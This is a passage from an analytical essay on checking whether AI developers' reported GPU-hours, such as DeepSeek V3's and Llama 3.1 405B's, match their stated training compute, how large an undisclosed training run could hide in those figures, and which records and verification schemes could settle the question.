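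Epoch AI's figure of 23% is based on a slower version of the H800. The figure is about 17% with the peak speed implied by the later data from Zhao and colleagues.

Stratechery, a technology newsletter, also checked the figures and concluded that the burden of proof was on the doubters. It used 333 billion operations per token, a third more than DeepSeek's own count, and the hours were still sufficient. It also addressed Mortonson's doubt about the chips. DeepSeek had reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, which Stratechery argued would make sense only with the H800's slower links. Implied utilization can't show which chip DeepSeek used, because the two chips have the same peak speed.

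#### What the calculation leaves open

The arithmetic shows that 2.664 million hours were enough for the training DeepSeek described, but not that DeepSeek used only that many. If the true figure were twice as high, the implied utilization would be 17%, still higher than Beam's. DeepSeek also had a reason to prefer a low figure. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that compute numbers were an important part of the story the company told about itself. But a company that wanted to hide its compute could have published no figure.

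DeepSeek also appears to have calculated the hours instead of metering them. It reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000. The 34.6% therefore describes the speed of training and excludes downtime. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, but doesn't say how long the cluster was idle. If 10% of the time was lost, the metered total would have been 2.96 million hours and the pretraining cost about $0.6 million higher, which is far too little to matter for the doubters' argument.

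The number of tokens is harder to check. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure at face value but pointed out that outsiders can verify a model's size, not how much data it was trained on (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 20 trillion tokens in the same hours, the implied utilization would be 47%, about the same as Llama 1's. Wani and colleagues and Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, both give 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's model, but presumably they both got the number from Meta, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

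Some people also doubted DeepSeek's reported compute because V3 outperformed Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice as much to train. Epoch AI attributed this to better algorithms, and Amodei estimated that V3 was at best in line with the usual fall in training costs. This evidence doesn't depend on DeepSeek's reported GPU hours, but it is much too imprecise to confirm them.

None of this shows how much compute DeepSeek used for research. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments from its reported GPU hours, but it does describe one experiment, a test of 8-bit training. DeepSeek trained models of two sizes in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats, each on roughly a trillion tokens, and compared the results. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size once in each format would take about 2.5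 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of V3's pretraining compute. The reported GPU hours and token count both leave out this experiment, so it creates no gap between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates.

DeepSeek's R1 shows the risk of inferring too much from a missing compute figure. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its paper because the number would reveal more chips than it had admitted to having. DeepSeek later published a figure of about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of V3's. This figure is also self-reported, but it is consistent with a small fleet of chips.

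### How much could Llama 3.1 405B's figures hide?

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, which would come to 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed. Each percentage point of utilization therefore equals 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used to train Llama 2 70B.

Meta reported an MFU of 38–43%, but the implied utilization is 34.5%. This difference corresponds to 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 70B's entire training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within that range.

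Attention and lost time are probably the reasons for the model's extra hours, and they could explain most or all of this gap. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 38% applies to training on very long sequences, and the chips were faster in the other stages. The next table therefore uses 400 and 430 TFLOP/s and shows how much compute is left after subtracting 6ND and attention. By NVIDIA's count for 8,192-token sequences, those two together come to 9% more than 6ND alone.

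| Average speed while training | No time lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 TFLOP/s | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | None |
| 430 TFLOP/s | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

Meta says it lost less than 10% of its training time. The public figures are therefore consistent with anything from almost no undisclosed training to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of it, or 17% of 6ND. There is no evidence that Meta hid anything. The range shows only how large a hidden run could be without being detectable from these figures. For comparison, the EU's 30% margin for this model is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

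Counting hours as well as FLOP gives a tighter limit. At 430 TFLOP/s, the disclosed training needs 26.7 million hours, leaving at most 4.1 million for anything else. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists 7.0 million hours for training Llama 3.1 70B. Another run like that wouldn't fit, even though its compute is close to the upper limit in the table. At that model's average speed of 260 TFLOP/s, 4.1 million hours would provide about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

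A hidden run the size of Llama 3 8B would be impossible to find this way. Willison quotes Meta saying that the 405B model's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. If average speed over the whole run changed by that much, the difference would be roughly 4 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that includes the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 3 8B.

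### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The developer has most of the missing evidence, because large training runs produce detailed records.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job records | Which jobs used which chips, and when | What each job calculated |
| Throughput logs | Tokens per second, slow periods and stoppages | Whether the logs are genuine |
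| Saved checkpoints | How the weights changed, and which steps the developer discarded | What happened between two checkpoints |
| Re-running part of the training | Whether the recorded data and settings produce the recorded weights | Other runs on the same or different chips |
| Chip inventories | How many chips the developer had | What it did with them |

Job records would settle most of these cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, they would show how many of the 30.84 million hours went to failures and whether any went to another model. For V3, they would replace the calculated hours with measured ones.

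Zhao and colleagues have published a small part of V3's throughput data. They report 19.9 seconds per training step, including 2.1 seconds when chips were waiting for work from other chips. The separate timings add up to the full step time, and the speed matches the 180,000 hours per trillion tokens in the earlier report. These details make an invented total for the run less likely, because more numbers would have to fit together. But they cover only the speed of typical steps and don't show how long the run lasted.

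#### Checking the records

Logs are also just statements by the developer, so several researchers have proposed ways to check them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system that would let governments verify rules on large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how they had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unrecorded stock.

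In Shavit's proposed system, saved copies of model weights would link chips to particular models, which GPU-hours can't do. Tracking chip sales would help detect runs that a developer leaves out of both totals. Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential and to avoid affecting consumer devices.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights. Such a proof could also cover the amount of data and compute, which would supply what Amodei pointed out was missing.

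One verification method tests a checkpoint on a piece of text to see whether the model trained on it. This works because a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it. Another method has the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, so that the developer can't choose a convenient one later. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of false proofs.

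Re-running random segments is a more direct check. An inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small rounding differences build up, so the inspector has to allow a tolerance.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If the records for 10% of the segments were false, re-running 30 random segments would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, assuming each check was reliable. If the run had 10,000 segments, those 30 would be 0.3% of the training, or about 93,000 H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

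Re-running training would confirm the number of tokens and the operations that 6ND is meant to count, but not how long the chips were idle. To explain a gap, the inspector would still need job records, ideally with readings from the activity counters that the 2026 paper *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* proposed using.

### Is a gap a good reason to investigate?

One reason to ask a developer about a gap is that it takes little effort. Anyone can calculate an implied utilization in a minute, and the developer can often answer from records it already has. Many answers would be useful even when nothing is wrong. An outsider who learned whether BLOOM's reported chip-hours included its spare chips, or whether Llama 3.2 1B's included its teacher model, could correct the published estimates. The calculation also catches unit errors and mismatched totals before other people copy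 them.

The main argument against treating an unexplained gap as a sign of undisclosed training is that it would raise many false alarms. A regulator that investigated every implied utilization below 30% would flag three of the seven models compared earlier, along with Beam, Apertus, OPT-175B and Llama 3.2 1B. For most of these, ordinary causes explain much of the shortfall, and no public evidence points to a hidden run.

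A fixed cutoff would also favor developers who calculate GPU-hours from 6ND and an assumed 40% utilization, because their figures will always pass. Metered hours that include every crash and idle period may fail. Developers who expected trouble over a low utilization figure could publish calculated hours, or none at all, and outsiders would lose the evidence that makes the check worthwhile.

Low implied utilization is a good reason to ask what the chip-hours cover, but weak grounds for an accusation. Implied utilization above about 60% for a large 16-bit run justifies a firmer request for records, because few innocent explanations remain once utilization has been calculated with the right conventions.

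How far to investigate a low figure should depend on whether the missing compute could change a decision. At full 16-bit speed, V3's 2.788 million reported chip-hours would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, but the chips would still have needed to average 50% of the 8-bit peak to reach the threshold, almost three times what the published figures imply. Undisclosed training within those hours therefore couldn't plausibly have put V3 over the threshold. But if a model's 6ND estimate were 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden run only a ninth as large would be enough to reach it.
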